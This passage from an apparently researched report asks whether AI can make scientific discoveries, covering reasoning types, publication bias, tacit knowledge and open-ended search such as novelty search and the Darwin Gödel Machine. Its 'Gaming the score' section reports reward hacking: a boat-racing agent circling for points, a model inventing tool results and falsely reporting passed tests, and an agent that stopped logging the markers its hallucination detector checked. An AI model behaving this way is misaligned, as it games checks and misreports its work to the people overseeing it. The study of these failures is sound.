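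During the eclipse of 1919, two British parties tested the theory's prediction that the Sun would bend starlight by 1.75 arcseconds. Arthur Eddington's party on the island of Príncipe measured about 1.6 arcseconds, and the other party, in Brazil, measured about 2.0. The party in Brazil also had blurred photographs that pointed to about half the predicted value, and the astronomers set them aside. The result made Einstein famous and won over many physicists, although his equations had not changed since 1915.

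### The positron and the predictions that failed

In 1928 Dirac combined quantum mechanics with special relativity in an equation for the electron. Special relativity relates a particle's energy *E* to its momentum *p* and mass *m* by *E*² = (*pc*)² + (*mc*²)². Since *E* is squared, it can be negative as well as positive, so Dirac's equation had solutions with negative energy, which he could not simply discard. In 1930 he proposed that empty space is full of negative-energy electrons, and that a gap among them would behave like a positively charged particle. He suggested that these gaps were protons. Other physicists objected that a gap must have the same mass as an electron, and a proton is about 1,836 times heavier. In 1931 Dirac accepted this and predicted a new particle, a positive electron. The next year Carl Anderson, who had not set out to test Dirac's idea, photographed the tracks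 of one among cosmic rays.

Physicists corrected Dirac's first mistake by argument alone, before anyone had seen the particle, which supports the view that reasoning can achieve a lot without new experiments. But Anderson soon found the positron by accident and would have done so without the prediction, so it saved less work than it seems to have.

Lists of discoveries that began with theory usually include Neptune, the positron and general relativity. They usually leave out failed predictions, such as Vulcan and the theory that Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed in 1974 to unite three of the four basic forces. Many physicists found that theory beautiful, and it implied that protons should occasionally decay. In the 1980s, physicists watched thousands of tonnes of water in underground tanks and did not find the predicted decays. This is a selection effect, because textbooks mostly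 leave out the failures. Nobody has a good count of the attempts, so the famous successes don't show how often a prediction made from existing evidence comes true.

Even the celebrated cases include errors that short accounts leave out. Einstein first predicted half the correct bending of light, and Dirac first took the positively charged particles implied by his theory to be protons. Language models can produce conjectures easily, so the share that turn out to be right matters even more for them than for physicists.

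### Zahavy's argument that language models can't jump

Tom Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaProof, draws a different lesson from Einstein's work in a position paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. He uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction means working out what follows from what is already known, as Le Verrier did when he calculated Uranus's path from Newton's law and the positions of the planets. Induction means finding a general rule in many cases, as Johannes Kepler did when he found that planets move in ellipses. Abduction means proposing something new that would explain a surprise, as Le Verrier did when he proposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off its calculated path.

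According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that language models can do ordinary abduction, the kind a doctor uses to pick the most likely disease from a list. He thinks they cannot invent an explanation that has no precedent in language, and he considers the equivalence principle such an explanation.

Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced the principle, because Newton's theory had almost no errors to learn from. Mercury travels about 538 million arcseconds around the Sun in a century, and the 43 arcseconds that Newton's theory fails to explain are about one part in 12 million. A program that only minimizes prediction error would gain almost nothing by replacing Newton's theory, and adding a planet such as Vulcan would be simpler than rebuilding space and time. Deduction could not have produced the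 principle either, because Einstein used it as a starting assumption. Zahavy concedes that a modern model, given Einstein's assumptions, could plausibly derive the equations. He also thinks that current systems could in principle catch the error of 1913 by testing which assumptions to drop.

Zahavy traces the missing step to Einstein's ability to imagine how it feels to stand in the box. He proposes connecting AI to world models, programs that simulate an environment and let an agent act in it, such as DeepMind's Genie. A future version of Genie might let an agent cut a lift's cable and see what happens inside. Zahavy limits the proposal to the physical sciences. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) considers his question in mathematics and argues that none of Peirce's three kinds of reasoning is enough to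 explain where new mathematical ideas come from.

If Zahavy is right, Einstein's discovery of the equivalence principle is a problem for Silver and Sutton's view, because no reward from the environment led him to it, and the test that made him famous came twelve years later. It is also a problem for the view that reasoning is enough, because a model could become perfect at finding patterns and drawing conclusions and still never propose the principle.

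Zahavy probably understates how much Einstein had to work with. In December 1907 Einstein wrote to Conrad Habicht that he hoped to explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity, so he had it in mind from the start. He also knew that inertial and gravitational mass were equal for no known reason, and that Newton's gravity, which acts instantly, contradicted special relativity. Neither fact would have added much to the prediction error of a program fitting planetary positions. But a reasoner can notice a contradiction without being told the size of an error, and Zahavy himself says that an AI could find a contradiction of this kind.

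His remedy also has a weakness, as the beam of light shows. Under Newton's theory, mechanical objects already behave the same way in the two boxes, and Einstein's new claim was that light does too. A simulator that followed the accepted physics of 1907 would show light bending in the accelerating box and going straight in the one on Earth, so an agent that trusted it would reject the equivalence principle. A simulator that learned from video would do no better, since no camera can record a drop smaller than a proton. Simulated worlds might still help an agent think of a principle, but they can't show that it holds beyond what their builders know.

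### Replies to Zahavy

Several replies appeared in August 2026. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, argue that Max Planck's quantum hypothesis of 1900 needed no imagined sensation. Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with radiation of frequency ν only in lumps of size *h*ν, where *h* is a constant. They say classical physics implied that a hot object should give off infinite energy, and that this absurd result forced him to change his assumptions. They are right that Planck was doing mathematics, but according to historians he was trying to account for new measurements of heat radiation that Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum had made in Berlin that autumn, which did not fit the formula he had been defending. Physicists only later made the infinite energy the centre of the story. So Planck's case counts against the need for a body, but new data prompted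 his theory.

Balani and Panda think that language models face no physical consequences for being wrong, which would push them to give up a failing rule. They cite tests in which a language model's accuracy fell from 100 to 17 per cent as the problems became less familiar, while the spread of probabilities over its next words barely changed. This suggests that the model could not detect when problems were beyond its ability. Balani and Panda say they have not tested whether a system that faced physical consequences for its errors would invent better theories.

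They also report a reply by Yong Zheng-Xin, who points out another route to general relativity. Richard Feynman later started from special relativity and quantum theory, supposed that a certain kind of massless particle carries gravity, and derived the same equations largely by deduction. Feynman already knew which equations he was trying to reach, and the quantum theory he used did not exist in 1907. Still, the example suggests that somebody would eventually have reached Einstein's equations without his thought experiment. Language models already help with calculations of this type. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) describes using GPT-5.2 Pro to help show that certain interactions between gravity's particles can occur, though physicists had long assumed they could not. That result follows from accepted theory, so Zahavy could accept it without giving up his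 argument.

Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body*, describes something closer to a counterexample, in which an AI model received a figure from a paper on gravitational waves. The model proposed that the mathematical structure in the figure was the same as one that astronomers use to map matter from the distorted shapes of galaxies, and then checked the match. The two fields share almost no useful search terms, so this resembles the connection between journals that Patel was asking for. Farmer calls the step identity abduction, and he requires that the prompt not supply the match, that the model state exactly which object corresponds to which, and that the check come after the guess. One episode is enough to refute the claim that no machine can do this, and Farmer uses it only for that. It doesn't show how often models make such matches or how many false ones they propose.

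Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tried to measure one part of the jump, which is giving up the obvious answer when it can't be right. In their simplest puzzle, one object points to a member of a hidden set, and every member of the set points to another object. The obvious guess is that the set has one member. The puzzle then adds a rule that swaps members of the set. The rule must move at least one member, but not the one the first object points to, and applying it twice must restore the original order. The set may have at most three members. A swap needs two members besides the fixed one, so the set must have exactly three.

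Three commercial models gave the obvious answer in 106 of 108 trials without the extra rules, and the correct new answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. With the extra rules, the fourteen models in the study gave the obvious answer only once in 13,300 attempts. Many models can evidently abandon an answer they would otherwise choose. But the puzzle told them which conditions the answer had to meet, whereas nobody had told Einstein in 1907 that gravity must bend light.

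## The case that the scientific record leaves out what a model would need

Einstein could test his theory against Mercury's orbit because astronomers had published a measurement that Newton's theory could not explain. In many fields, researchers seldom publish results that contradict their hopes. Some scientists think that these missing results, along with the practical details that articles omit, largely explain why language models have been slow to make discoveries. If they are right, a fuller record might help models as much as new experiments would.

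### One success out of one

Suppose twenty research groups each test whether a vitamin improves memory, and the vitamin does nothing. Each group uses the usual 5 per cent threshold, so the vitamin has a 5 per cent chance of passing each test by luck. The chance that at least one group gets a positive result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Say exactly one does. If that group publishes and the other nineteen don't, anyone who searches the literature will find a single test, with a positive result.

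Suppose also that a test would detect the effect 80 per cent of the time if the vitamin worked. A reader who trusts the published paper will conclude that its result is 16 times as likely if the vitamin works as if it doesn't (0.8/0.05). Someone who saw all twenty results would conclude the opposite, because one success and nineteen failures are about 450 billion times as likely if the vitamin does nothing (0.05 × 0.95¹⁹)/(0.8 × 0.2¹⁹).

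A reader with only one paper can't work out from it how many groups tried the experiment, however carefully they reason. They can distrust lone positive results in general, but they can't tell which ones deserve distrust.

### How many results go missing

To measure the gap, researchers need a list of studies drawn up before the results were known. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, used the archive of TESS, an American programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists whose proposals pass a competitive review. They followed 221 studies from 2002 to 2012 and emailed the researchers whose work they couldn't trace. About 60 per cent of the studies with strong results were published, but only 20 per cent of those with null results, where the data did not support the hypothesis. Researchers never wrote up 65 per cent of the null results.

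Once researchers had written a paper, the strength of its results made no significant difference to its chances of being published, so most of the filtering happened before any editor was involved. Of 26 researchers who explained why they had not written up a null result, 15 had given up because they thought nobody would publish it. Two of the 26 later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit. A model can't learn about most of these null results by reading more, because nobody wrote them up.

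Unpublished drug trials are easier to trace, because a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must report its trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whatever the results. Researchers can then compare the FDA's files with the journals. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist, and his colleagues first did this for 74 trials of twelve antidepressants. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, the FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the 36 that the FDA judged negative or questionable, 22 never appeared, and most of the others appeared as successes. As a result, 94 per cent of the published trials looked successful, while the FDA judged only 51 per cent of all 74 positive.

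Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs. The journals accurately reported 47 per cent of the negative trials, up from 11 per cent. They still exaggerated how well the drugs worked, but by half as much as before. One of the four drugs, vilazodone, comes close to the example of the twenty groups. The FDA's files contain seven trials of it, and journals published only the two positive ones.

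Between the two sets of trials, new rules began requiring companies to register trials and report the results, which probably explains some of the improvement. The FDA's reviews are also public, so a model trained on them can correct for the bias in the journals without new trials, but few other fields have records like these.

Psychologists have tried another remedy, the Registered Report, in which a journal accepts a study for publication before anyone knows the results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison in which 96 per cent of 152 ordinary psychology papers had positive results, but only 44 per cent of 71 Registered Reports did. Researchers may save this format for their riskier ideas, which would explain part of the difference.

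### Recipes that nobody could follow

Even when researchers publish a success, they may not give enough detail for anyone to repeat it. From 2013 to 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that the team could not write a complete protocol for any of the 193 from the paper alone. For 17 experiments they needed only a few clarifications, such as catalogue numbers or how densely the cells were growing. Ten needed extreme clarification. For one of these, the paper omitted how many cells to inject into each mouse and exactly how many days to wait before measuring.

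The original scientists were very or extremely helpful with 41 per cent of the experiments, and gave no help or never replied for 32 per cent. Where the team could go ahead, it sent its protocols to peer reviewers before starting work, but 67 per cent of the protocols still needed changes once work began. The team could make only 41 per cent of those changes. It completed 50 experiments.

Better reporting would fix many of these gaps, since catalogue numbers and cell counts are easy to write down. Poor reporting is a less likely explanation for the later changes, because by then the replicators and reviewers had made the protocols as complete as they could. In a crystal-growth experiment, Google researchers also found published recipes hard to reproduce.

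### Polanyi's bicycle and Collins's lasers

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argued in the 1950s that some knowledge can never be fully written down. He called it tacit knowledge, and one of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers toward that side, and to stay up she must follow a curve of radius

*r* = *v*² / (*g* tan *θ*),

where *v* is her speed, *θ* the angle of her lean and *g* the strength of gravity. Cyclists obey this rule without knowing it, and nobody learns to ride by studying it.

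Harry Collins, a British sociologist, found something similar among physicists. In the early 1970s, he interviewed scientists in British laboratories who were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new carbon dioxide laser developed in Canada. The Canadians had published their design, but Collins found no laboratory that had built a working laser from published articles alone. Those that succeeded had all dealt personally with people who had already built one, and some laboratories with such contacts still failed. Georgescu and Narayanamurti quote one of the scientists Collins interviewed, who said that what people publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

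One missing detail was that the wire between a capacitor and the laser's upper electrode had to be short. Builders who copied the layout of a working machine kept it short without knowing that this mattered, while others, working from a circuit diagram, might put the capacitor on the bench and use a longer wire. At first nobody could have written the rule down, because nobody knew it. Once physicists understood the electrical reason, they could state the rule in a sentence.

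Some tacit knowledge is unwritten only for now. Georgescu and Narayanamurti would like laboratories to film their procedures and use AI to draft guides to common failures from their notebooks. They also expect that robots will have to practise in the laboratory, as doctoral students do. A film of every early TEA laser would have shown the short wires, but also many other details. To learn that the length of the wire mattered, somebody would have had to compare many lasers with wires of different lengths, or change the length and see what happened.

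### What recovered failures did for machine learning

To test their view, Georgescu and Narayanamurti propose that developers train one model on what worked in a scientific field and another on the failures as well, then give both the same test. Chemists have run several similar experiments.

In 2016, Paul Raccuglia and colleagues at Haverford College in Pennsylvania searched their laboratory's old notebooks for failed syntheses that nobody had published. They trained a program on both the failures and the successes to predict which conditions would produce crystals of vanadium selenites, a family of compounds. According to *Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026), the conditions the program recommended worked 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for conditions that chemists chose.

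This was a contest between a program and chemists, so it doesn't show how much the failures contributed. They must have contributed something, because a program trained only on successes can fit its data perfectly by always predicting success. As a result, according to *Enhancing chemical synthesis*, models trained only on successful reactions may propose unrealistic ways to make a molecule.

Chemists have also found that a large collection of published successes can be of little use for choosing reaction conditions. In 2022, Wiktor Beker, Bartosz Grzybowski and colleagues collected more than 10,000 published examples of Suzuki coupling, a reaction that drug chemists often use to join two pieces of a molecule. They trained several kinds of models to choose the best solvent and base for each case. None did significantly better than recommending whatever chemists used most often. The models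 had learned the chemists' habits, which may depend as much on which chemicals are on hand as on what works best.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from work by Felix Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues. Collections of 37,000 to 190,000 published reactions, in which one reagent dominated, did not produce a useful predictor, but a few thousand examples that were more varied helped.

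Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues at IBM have since used reinforcement learning to tune a language model of chemical reactions on failed reactions as well as successful ones (*Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, 2025). In one controlled dataset, the model made good predictions from as few as 20 successes and at least 40 times as many failures. That is good evidence that a model can learn from failures when successes are scarce, though someone still had to run the 800 or more failed reactions.

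### Tests on general language models

The evidence on general-purpose language models is thinner. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Ding and Li in which models worked on simulated discovery problems. The models could extend known results, but they consistently missed anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. Bisht and colleagues conclude that a model can't learn when to give up on a hypothesis from a literature full of successes. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it included no model that had learned from failures. Scientists also make this mistake. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern that crystallographers considered impossible. He later won a Nobel Prize for it, but his colleagues resisted it for years despite having plenty of experience of failure.

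In their own experiment, Bisht and colleagues gave twelve models from four companies the text of 102 recent papers. For each paper, they asked every model ten times for a new hypothesis that went beyond it. They then scored the hypotheses for similarity in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Two hypotheses about the same materials science paper scored 0.72 on average if they came from the same model, and 0.64 if they came from different companies' models. Hypotheses about different papers scored 0.39. By another measure, ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models to only 3.6.

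Asking a second company's model therefore adds little. One reason may be that all the models were trained on the same literature, though Bisht and colleagues think later training, in which people reward answers that seem familiar, matters more. The researchers did not ask human scientists for hypotheses about the same papers, so nobody knows whether their hypotheses would have varied more.

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, estimates the "null result gap", which is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that hold up. For psychology, Chauhan takes the first share to be about 92 per cent and bases the second on a project that replicated about 36 per cent of 100 studies, which gives a gap of 0.56. This probably overstates the gap, since a true result can also fail to replicate.

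Chauhan then supposes that an AI system makes the bias 1.4 times worse when it searches the literature, 1.3 times worse when it summarises what it finds, and 1.2 times worse when another model grades the summary. Multiplied together, these make the bias 2.18 times worse. Chauhan chose the three factors as cautious round numbers based on related research, and nobody measured them in a working system.

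Chauhan's main example is ego depletion, the theory that people use up their self-control as they exercise it. A large study in many laboratories found little support for the theory in 2016, but an AI system that found only the early studies might still propose new treatments based on it. That failure is famous, so current models' training data probably covers it. A theory whose failures in a few laboratories were never published would be more likely to mislead the models.

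Lee proposes a test of whether models are too optimistic. Researchers would give them the starting details of 200 to 500 finished clinical trials, ask how likely each was to succeed, and compare the answers with what happened. They would then repeat the test after showing the models records of related failures. Lee has not run the test, and admits that learning about failures might not improve a language model's judgement as it does a senior scientist's.

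### Failed attempts inside AI companies

AI companies now produce many failed attempts. On 8 September 2026, the day OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that nobody can see a clear boundary between the problems AI can solve and those it can't. He blamed this partly on how fast the technology is changing and partly on "the refusal of AI companies to disclose their negative results" or the process behind their solutions. According to the Free Press Journal, he also argued that dead ends often lead to later breakthroughs. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reported a related point he made in March, that mathematicians who work slowly toward a proof also record instructive dead ends and detours, which are lost when an AI goes straight to the result.

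OpenAI has disclosed some information about its failures. Kiến Thức's *Nhà toán học hàng đầu phải giấu ý tưởng vì sợ AI* reports that the company's 377 published solutions came from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of roughly 9 per cent. The vitamin example lacked this kind of number. Mathematicians can use it to judge how often the model fails, but not to learn which approaches the model tried on the other 3,600 or so problems, or why they failed.

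The nineteen groups in that example wrote nothing, but AI agents produce text as they work. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents in parallel on the Navier–Stokes problem, and most of what they tried presumably led nowhere. The company may well have kept that text and could train later models on it, while everyone else learns only about the successes. Some successes stay private too. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI has withheld its 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, while five physicists decide what to do with it.

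Mathematicians may also start to share less. Tao warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a promising problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, and Kiến Thức reports that some mathematicians have begun to keep unfinished ideas to themselves.

### What a complete record could do

If every laboratory published all its results, researchers would still need experiments, though fewer of them. In the earlier example of 1,000 compounds of which only one works, a chemist who starts from nothing needs about 500 tests on average. If other laboratories have already published failed tests of 600 of the compounds, she needs about 200. She could skip testing only if they had ruled out 999.

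Even a complete record would contain only what people had chosen to try. In 2019 several of the Haverford chemists went back to old notebooks, which included failed reactions, and found that chemists had kept returning to the same popular conditions. The researchers then ran 548 experiments with randomly chosen ingredients and conditions and found that popularity was unrelated to success. Models trained on a small set of random experiments made better predictions than models trained on larger sets that chemists had chosen.

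Failures can also be hard to interpret. Lee distinguishes a sound test that finds no effect from a badly run test, and notes that often nobody can tell which has happened. In Ding's example, an antibody shows no sign of binding to its target. It may bind weakly, it may have folded badly, or the cells may have made too little of it. A model reading the notebook could list these explanations, but choosing between them would require more measurements.

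Old records do sometimes contain discoveries. Ding describes how Kozlov and colleagues used machine learning to search for previously unnoticed reactions in about 22,000 old mass spectrometry records, which show the masses of the molecules in a sample. They found some, then confirmed several in the laboratory. *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar approach, in which a model predicts which reactions will fail and automated equipment tests the predictions.

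Georgescu and Narayanamurti treat mathematics as an exception to their view, because mathematicians write down more of their reasoning than other scientists. But mathematicians seldom publish failed proofs either, and models have made many of their clearest discoveries in mathematics. A model that can check proofs in Lean can produce thousands of failures of its own and learn from each. The chess engine Stockfish is also a difficulty for the view. Its developers post their test results, including failed ones, on a public website, yet METR saw no clear change in the engine's rate of improvement, though that may only be because few people have applied AI to it. In a laboratory, one failure can take weeks of work and use up a batch of materials, so a model can't produce its own failures as easily, and a record of other people's would help it far more.

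## The case that feedback alone is not enough and exploration must be open-ended

The developers of the chess engine Stockfish judge a proposed change by playing thousands of games with and without it. This test is accurate and easy to run, but ideas for what to try have to come from elsewhere. For example, the engine made one of its biggest gains in 2020, when the developers adopted a kind of neural network that Yu Nasu had invented two years earlier for shogi, a Japanese board game. Test games then confirmed that the network helped.

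Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who worked together at the University of Central Florida, argue that a fixed score rewards whatever resembles the goal, while the steps that lead to important discoveries often look nothing like it. If astronomers in the 1860s had paid mathematicians only for progress on Mercury's orbit, they would have paid Riemann nothing for his work on curved spaces, which Einstein later needed to explain that orbit.

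Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia and Tim Rocktäschel of Google DeepMind have applied the idea to modern AI. They want machines to search in an open-ended way, which means producing things that are both new and learnable, with no fixed final goal. They agree with Silver and Sutton that a learner has to act and see what happens, but they doubt that a reward for one goal is a good enough guide.

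### Deception in a maze

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) use a woven finger trap to explain deception, their term for a reasonable-looking score steering a search away from the solution. The trap tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push them together, which seems to trap them more firmly.

They tested the idea with a simulated robot in a maze. The robot had six sensors that measured the distance to nearby walls and four that showed roughly where the goal was, and a small neural network turned these readings into steering. The program searched for a network that could drive the robot to the goal. It started with very simple networks, tried each one in the maze, copied the high scorers with small random changes, and gradually added units and connections.

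In the ordinary version, which Lehman and Stanley call objective search, a robot scored more the closer it finished to the goal. Suppose one robot drives into a dead end and stops 2 units from the goal, on the wrong side of a wall. Another takes the only open route, which at first leads away from the goal, and is 30 units from the goal when its time runs out. Objective search copies the first robot, and its descendants crowd into the dead end. The score measures the straight-line distance correctly, but the robot can't drive through walls. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) explains that such a score removes the intermediate solutions the search needs.

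### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards robots for doing something new:

1. The researchers choose how to describe a robot's behaviour. In the maze, they used the point where it finished.
2. The program runs each network and records that point.
3. It scores the network by how far the point lies from the nearest points that other robots have reached.
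4. If the score is above a threshold, the program saves the point in a permanent archive, so later robots gain little by finishing there again.
5. The program copies the high scorers with small random changes and starts again at step 2.

It also checks whether any robot has reached the goal, but only so that it knows when to stop. The novelty score of a finishing point *x* is

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ₁) + dist(*x*, μ₂) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)],

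where μ₁ to μₖ are the *k* nearest points in the archive and the current population, and dist is the square of the straight-line distance. Take *k* = 3. If a robot stops in a crowded corner, 1, 2 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours, it scores (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3. If it stops in an unexplored corridor, 10, 11 and 12 units from the nearest points, it scores (100 + 121 + 144)/3, or about 122.

At first, a robot can score well by hitting a wall that no other robot has hit. Once robots have reached all the easy places, only one that can steer round corners will reach a new place. Lehman and Stanley expected the same of a two-legged robot learning to walk. It can earn points for falling over in new ways, but eventually it has to take a few steps to do anything new.

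The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal. In random selection, the program assigned scores by chance. The last row comes from *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), a later test by other researchers.

| Maze | Runs | Novelty search | Objective search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 100 | 5 | 2 | not reported |
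| Extremely hard (2017) | 100 | 48 | 0 | 0 |

In the hard maze, searching by distance to the goal worked no better than choosing at random. In the medium maze, this objective search always succeeded but needed about 56,000 trials on average, compared with 18,000 for novelty search. In the 2017 study, rewarding robots for departing from what the program predicted they would do next solved the hardest maze in 67 of 100 runs.

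In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley argue that the more ambitious a goal is, the less a score based on it helps the search. Their mazes fit that claim, but they designed the mazes to be deceptive, and nobody has measured how many scientific problems are like them. Someone trying to make a battery last 5 per cent longer may get there through small improvements that each raise the score.

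### Picbreeder and POET

Stanley's group had seen something similar on Picbreeder, a website it set up in the late 2000s. Visitors chose the pictures they liked from a set, and the site bred variations on them. Anyone could continue from a picture someone else had made. Stanley bred a car from another visitor's alien face, whose eyes became the wheels. In 2011 he and Brian Woolley gave the same algorithm some of the site's pictures as explicit targets, and it failed to reproduce them.

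In 2019 Stanley, Lehman, Clune and Rui Wang applied the idea to simulated two-legged walkers in a program called POET. It pairs each walker with its own obstacle course, makes small changes to the courses, and keeps the new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard. It also occasionally tries walkers on each other's courses. Some walkers crossed courses that the researchers could not teach a walker to cross by training it only on that course, because the walker needed skills it could only learn elsewhere. POET will stall, though, once its walkers can cross every terrain that its settings can describe.

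### New and learnable

Novelty alone is easy to produce, since random noise never repeats itself. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a position paper that Rocktäschel co-wrote at Google DeepMind, therefore add a second requirement. They imagine an observer who watches a system produce one thing after another and tries to predict what comes next. Write ℓ(*t*, *T*) for the observer's error in predicting item *T* after seeing the first *t* items, and E for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold:

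- **It is novel.** For any *t* and any later item *T*, there is a still later item *T*′ with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. An observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict.
- **It is learnable.** For any item *T* and any *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. Seeing more of what came before always helps.

A television that shows random noise fails the first condition, as a fair die does. Once the observer knows that each face has a probability of one in six, the expected loss stays at −log(1/6), about 1.8, on every throw instead of rising. A television that someone keeps switching to new, unrelated kinds of noise fails the second condition. The observer may be surprised each time, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

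Hughes and colleagues think that AlphaGo counts as open-ended. As it trained, each version played winning moves that professionals thought unlikely. The professionals could study these moves and improve, but later versions still beat them. This judgment depends on the observer, however. An observer who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in any version of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and an average club player would eventually be unable to learn from it.

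Hughes and colleagues argue that a language model trained on a fixed collection of text is not open-ended for anyone who can model that collection, because such an observer eventually stops being surprised by its output. They make an exception for a model that recombines ideas in its context and has some outside check on whether the results are valid. Such models have become the norm since 2024, because developers now routinely connect models to proof checkers and software tests.

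Open-endedness requires that people can learn from the results, but this report's definition of a discovery does not. A system that kept producing correct proofs nobody could follow would be making discoveries, but it would not be open-ended for mathematicians. Hughes and colleagues also allow for systems that are open-ended only for a time, because it is hard to show that anything is open-ended forever. Their example is AdA, a DeepMind agent trained on up to 25 billion variations of tasks in a simulated world, whose new abilities began to level off after about a month.

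### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Clune's group has since used an archive like the one in novelty search to improve AI agents that write software. In the 2000s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests each change on programming problems instead.

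Their system begins with one simple agent, a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours those that score well and have produced few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the programming problems and proposes a new feature for itself.
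3. It writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the copy on the programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The language model's weights stay fixed, and only the code around it changes. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent's score on part of SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from Python projects, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score on the full set rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, although it had not been developed on those exercises, so its improvement was not specific to SWE-bench.

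Two of the changes that led to the best SWE-bench agent, in rounds 4 and 56, lowered the score. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded both. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest working agent, the results were worse, because one bad change made every later improvement harder.

Two facts weaken this as evidence about discovery. First, the system still favours agents with high scores on a fixed benchmark, so it combines open-ended search with search toward an objective. Zhang and colleagues say that a truly open-ended version would also have to change the problems. Second, the best agents' improvements, such as editing a few lines instead of a whole file or making several attempts and choosing the best, were techniques that human engineers already used. The experiment is still good evidence that keeping weaker candidates helps a search.

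Several other systems have taken up the approach. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs. This deals with deception directly, since an agent that performs poorly can have excellent descendants. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

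Zhang and colleagues' agents could not edit the procedure that picks parents and manages the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can change how they modify themselves, and calls them "fully open-ended". Hughes and colleagues would instead ask whether the systems keep producing output that surprises people and that people can learn from.

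### Gaming the score

Fixed scores can also fail because a system games them, as Byrnes's imagined agent does by putting its fitness tracker in a paint shaker. Researchers call this reward hacking or objective hacking. It differs from deception because even a perfect score may be worthless. In the maze, a robot with the best possible score would have been at the goal, and the difficulty was getting there.

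In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. Its average score was about 20 per cent higher than that of human players, but it never finished the race.

Zhang and colleagues saw a subtler case. During long tasks, the model in their agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes made up a command and its result instead of running anything. For example, it might report that all the tests had passed when it had not run them. The researchers had the Darwin Gödel Machine try to fix this. Their software put markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool, so if the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a tool's output. The best possible score was 2.

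One agent scored 1.67 legitimately, with changes such as deleting tool results from its text when no tool had run. Another reached a perfect score of 2 after only two changes to the original code. It still produced imaginary commands, but the detector could no longer find them because the agent had stopped writing the markers to the log. Its instructions had told it not to alter those markers. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that this kind of hacking was more common when the agents could see the code.

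Open-ended search doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, because a system that tries many unusual things will find more loopholes. Novelty search has no goal score to game, but a program can satisfy it with pointless variety, as the noisy television shows.

### Changing the evaluator

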